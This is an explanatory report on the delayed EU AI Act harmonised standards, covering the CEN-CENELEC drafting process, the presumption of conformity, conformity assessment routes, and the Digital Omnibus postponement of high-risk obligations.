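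After the new deadline passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took steps to speed up the work. At the end of September 2025 they postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* adds that a draft can skip the formal vote, normally the last step before publication, if the enquiry is positive. In that case, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

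This last measure could harm technical quality. If a BSI engineer found a gap in prEN 18282 during the enquiry and the draft then skipped the formal vote, the correction would miss the first edition, even if every expert agreed with it. The small drafting group also gives fewer people control over the wording. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry remained open to everyone. But in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in the development of the AI standards, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

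EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get through the whole process. It specifies how providers should set up and maintain the internal system that keeps their work in line with the AI Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It also addresses cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026), but a quality management standard cannot replace detailed requirements for resisting attacks. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of its enquiry, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption and its citation in the Official Journal. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that a second AI Act standard has been adopted or cited there.

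| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission issues the first request, M/593 | European Commission |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays | European Commission |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the standards bodies miss | European Commission and DIN |
| 14–16 October 2025 | The technical boards adopt the faster procedure and aim for the end of 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
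| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry on quality management | Smith |
| 7 May 2026 | Enquiry on cybersecurity begins | CEN-CENELEC |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC adopts EN 18286 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 15 July 2026 | German comment period on cybersecurity ends | DIN |
| 4 August 2026 | Separate robustness project begins | DIN |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes a harmonised standard after its citation | Digital Policy Alert |
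| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard | CEN-CENELEC |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires | European Commission |
| 30 May 2027 | Planned publication of the logging standard | CEN-CENELEC |

The result of the vote on prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, is not public. The draft's planned publication date is plausible if the vote went well. EN 18286 took 255 days from the start of its enquiry to adoption, and at the same pace prEN 18282 would be adopted on 17 January 2027. EN 18286 was cited three months after adoption, so the same interval would put citation of prEN 18282 in April 2027. But JTC 21's past dates have been unreliable, and this draft went to enquiry more than eight months after its August 2025 target.

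The robustness standard will take longer. Even if its enquiry had opened at the start of December 2026, at the pace of EN 18286 the standard would be adopted in August 2027, months after the Commission's request expires. The Commission would presumably have to extend the request again or issue a new one. Providers have more time because the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

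## What does presumption of conformity give a provider, and why is it disputed?

In October 2026, EN 18286, the quality management standard, became the first AI Act standard to give providers a presumption of conformity. Normally a provider must show that it complies with the law. If it has followed a harmonised standard, however, an authority that doubts its compliance must prove that it does not comply, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on the standards.

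### How a standard gets its legal effect

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, applying a standard gives a provider the presumption only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have adopted remains an ordinary technical document until the Commission has checked it against the law and cited it. If CEN and CENELEC published the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 and the Commission cited it in April, a provider who applied it in February would have no presumption until April.

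In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it assesses whether a standard guarantees the level of protection the law requires and fulfils the standardisation request. Its AI Office makes this assessment with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as practice. Seven officials were also registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could comment on drafts but not write them.

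Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. The presumption covers only the requirements listed there. The draft cybersecurity standard leaves out conventional IT security, for example, so a provider would probably have to show in some other way that its passwords and servers are secure enough.

An authority can still rebut the presumption. Suppose a provider of recruitment software has followed the cybersecurity standard, but researchers show that any applicant can reach the top of the list by adding one odd phrase. The authority can use this as evidence that the software breaks the law. If the standard itself is flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its citation.

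The standard also remains voluntary, so a provider may meet the law with its own methods, though few will probably want to. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers's point that extra cost and administrative difficulty usually drive companies to the standard.

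### When standards let a provider assess itself

For some biometric systems, harmonised standards also determine who carries out the conformity assessment. Suppose a firm sells face-recognition software that scans the crowd at a stadium for people the club has banned. This is remote biometric identification, which is in the first group of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The software must meet the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

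If the firm has applied harmonised standards to show this, it can either do the assessment itself or use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the job, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. It must use a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if there are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications (rules the Commission can write as a substitute). If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the firm needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

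In December 2026 the firm could not choose self-assessment on the basis of standards. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Section 3 of the chapter, and no standard for a Section 2 requirement has been cited. The late robustness standard could therefore matter a great deal to this firm. Article 43 doesn't explicitly cover the case where standards exist for every subject except robustness. The Commission's summary calls for a notified body when standards are "not fully applied", so the firm would probably need one in that case.

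A provider of recruitment software, by contrast, assesses its own system whether or not it uses a standard, because Article 43 prescribes self-assessment for all the other groups of uses in Annex III. The presumption strengthens this provider's defence against an authority but does not simplify the procedure.

For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let the manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept this condition. It added that a high-risk label alone does not oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor, according to the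 text in the EU's Official Journal. It did not change the rules for biometric systems or recruitment software.

### Other routes for cybersecurity

A provider doesn't have to wait for the cybersecurity standard, because the Act has three other routes to a similar legal effect:

| Route | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Following rules that the Commission has adopted in place of a standard | Whichever requirements the rules cover |
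| Cybersecurity Act (Article 42(2)) | A certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal | Cybersecurity, as far as the certificate or statement covers it |
| Cyber Resilience Act (Article 42(3)) | Meeting the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements | Cybersecurity |

The European Commission's *Article 41*, which the Omnibus left unchanged, lets the Commission adopt common specifications only under two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard for the requirement and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The cybersecurity draft missed its deadline, but it is so far advanced that the Commission would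 struggle to meet the second condition. Robustness is a better candidate for common specifications because no draft of its separate standard is public.

A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act gives a presumption of conformity only for what it covers. If it covers encryption and access control but not data poisoning, the provider would have to find a scheme that tests for attacks on AI, or prove protection against data poisoning separately.

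The Cyber Resilience Act route looks more generous because, under the new paragraph in the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system that meets the conditions is "deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But this route already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus only stated it in the AI Act as well. The recital on this change in the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026) limits the effect to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity. A manufacturer that has secured its software in the ordinary way but ignored adversarial examples is therefore unlikely to benefit fully.

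Neither route in Article 42 helps with robustness. They may not help the stadium firm avoid a notified body either, because the rule on biometric systems mentions only harmonised standards and common specifications.

### Can a standard leave the threshold to the provider?

The draft cybersecurity standard seems to let providers set and justify their own acceptance criteria, so critics can fairly ask what an authority would have to disprove. In the BSI's traffic-sign audit, the verdict on rain depended on whether the threshold was 90% or 75%. Two competitors could each choose one of these thresholds, justify it, and claim the same presumption of conformity.

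The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) is the closest thing to an official answer, although it gives its authors' views, not the Commission's. It accepts that no general standard can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system, but it says that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. It says a standard should give clear criteria for choosing a threshold and specify the evidence the provider must produce. For cybersecurity, a standard should set objectives and explain how to verify them by testing, even if it can't prescribe the measures.

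This is a reasonable compromise, because a single accuracy figure for road signs, job applications and X-rays would be arbitrary. Providers also have less freedom than it seems, since a provider that gives a careless justification hasn't met a clause requiring a proper one and can't rely on the presumption. But if the final cybersecurity standard requires a justification without saying what makes one adequate, an authority will have little to check it against. The Commission required objectively verifiable criteria in its request, so it would then have good grounds to refuse or restrict the standard's citation.

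### Should Europe reuse international standards?

International standards are attractive because they already exist, and a company that sells worldwide would rather follow one set of rules. The Commission says international standards are preferred in European standardisation where they fit, and CEN can adopt an ISO standard unchanged or refer to parts of it.

The objection to using existing international standards is that many have a different purpose from the AI Act. According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using it, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If recruitment software rejects qualified women, a company managing risks to itself may decide that a lawsuit is unlikely. Under the AI Act, the harm to the women counts even if none of them finds out. For a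 similar reason, the Commission asked for a new quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

This objection is weaker for robustness and cybersecurity than for risk management. A method for measuring how blurred pictures affect a network's performance works the same way whoever benefits from it. The Joint Research Centre therefore expected European robustness standards to build on ISO/IEC techniques, and thought that controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family would suit the ordinary computers that an AI system runs on. Most international work on attacks specific to AI was guidance, so the Centre found less to reuse there, and new European text was needed in any case.

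### Who should settle questions of fundamental rights?

Some technical choices are also political. If face recognition makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Berendt and colleagues argue that such decisions need public debate and that private standards bodies should not make them. They point out that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, and that the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

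Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, took a similar argument to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the affiliations of the experts who draft the standards, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results, but it maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies, whose work is private and based on consensus. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that neglects fundamental rights, and Article 41 would then allow it to write common specifications. These powers work best against a standard that is plainly inadequate, because an official who reads a finished draft may not notice that the committee considered a stricter limit and dropped it.

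The Commission's position on transparency was weaker. In August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on whether all relevant groups can take part effectively, but such a report is hard to judge without knowing whom the experts work for. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more transparency, which suggests that the Commission's reply did not satisfy her.

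### Can small firms and civil society take part?

Large international companies do most of the committee work, according to legal research cited by Berendt and colleagues. European interest groups can comment on drafts and propose changes, but they have no vote and often lack technical staff. The AI Act directs participants to seek a balanced representation of interests, but Berendt and colleagues consider this provision too weak to bind anyone.

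The paper also criticises the Commission for issuing its first standardisation request in May 2023, before the Act's rules on consulting stakeholders applied. This criticism is partly out of date, because the Commission replaced the request in June 2025, when the Act was already in force.

The Commission points to an inclusiveness group within JTC 21 and to public funding. StandICT.eu has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work on information technology standards in general, or roughly €7,800 each. That would help a small firm send someone to a few meetings, but it would not pay for an engineer to follow several drafts for years.

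For most small firms, the cost of using the standards probably matters more than a seat on the committee. The Omnibus helps somewhat by letting more small companies simplify their quality management and technical documentation. It also obliges the Commission to request standards that let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and the safety law for its product together, which should avoid some duplicate testing.

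### Is self-assessment enough?

A presumption of conformity is worth more to a provider that assesses itself, because no outsider checks before the product goes on sale whether the provider followed the standard. Berendt and colleagues want mandatory third-party audits for all high-risk systems. The Commission could partly achieve this without a new law, because Article 43 allows it to extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III.

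Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They cite a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and Workday's software for screening job applicants. They argue that internal checks missed the harm in both cases. But neither system had been assessed under the AI Act, so the cases don't show what such an assessment would miss. They also overstate the Workday case. The American court conditionally certified an age discrimination claim, which allowed it to proceed collectively, but did not find that the software had discriminated.

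Two of the nine authors, Vasilios Danos and Fabian Langer, work for TÜViT, the company that tested the traffic-sign network with the BSI and ZF. They know from experience what an outside auditor can find, but their employer would gain from a rule that made such audits compulsory. None of the authors is from the BSI. Neither von Twickel nor the BSI is known to have commented publicly on self-assessment or the other disputes about the standards' legal effect.

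### Should the law wait for late standards?

Most high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this through the Digital Omnibus, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The start would depend on whether standards and other support were available, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates for the two main groups of systems. The law firm A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had both rejected the condition and insisted on fixed dates.

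The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. It set these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

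The delay applies only to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and users. Articles 40 to 43 are in Section 5, so the rules on standards and presumption already apply.

In the recitals, the Council of the European Union cites late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Starting on time would have raised providers' costs too much. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also describes the aim as giving companies access to the standards before the requirements take effect. A provider that guessed what "appropriate" robustness meant in 2026 might have had to redo its tests a year later.

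However, people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, although its requirements have been public since 2024. The Commission's conditional start might have protected these applicants sooner if the standards had been ready early, and it could not have come later than the fixed dates. But it would have given any company that preferred a delay a reason to prolong the discussions in JTC 21. With fixed dates, providers get no extra time if work on a standard is slow, and they bear the risk that the standard comes too late.

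That risk is considerable. If the robustness standard progressed from now on as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission would cite it in about November 2027, only weeks before the first deadline. If the citation came after that deadline, the requirements would still apply, and providers would have to demonstrate robustness without a presumption of conformity.

The delay also increases the number of systems that are exempt from the rules. If a provider lawfully sells or puts into service one unit of a system before the system's deadline, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Recruitment software that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended only for private companies have no final deadline.
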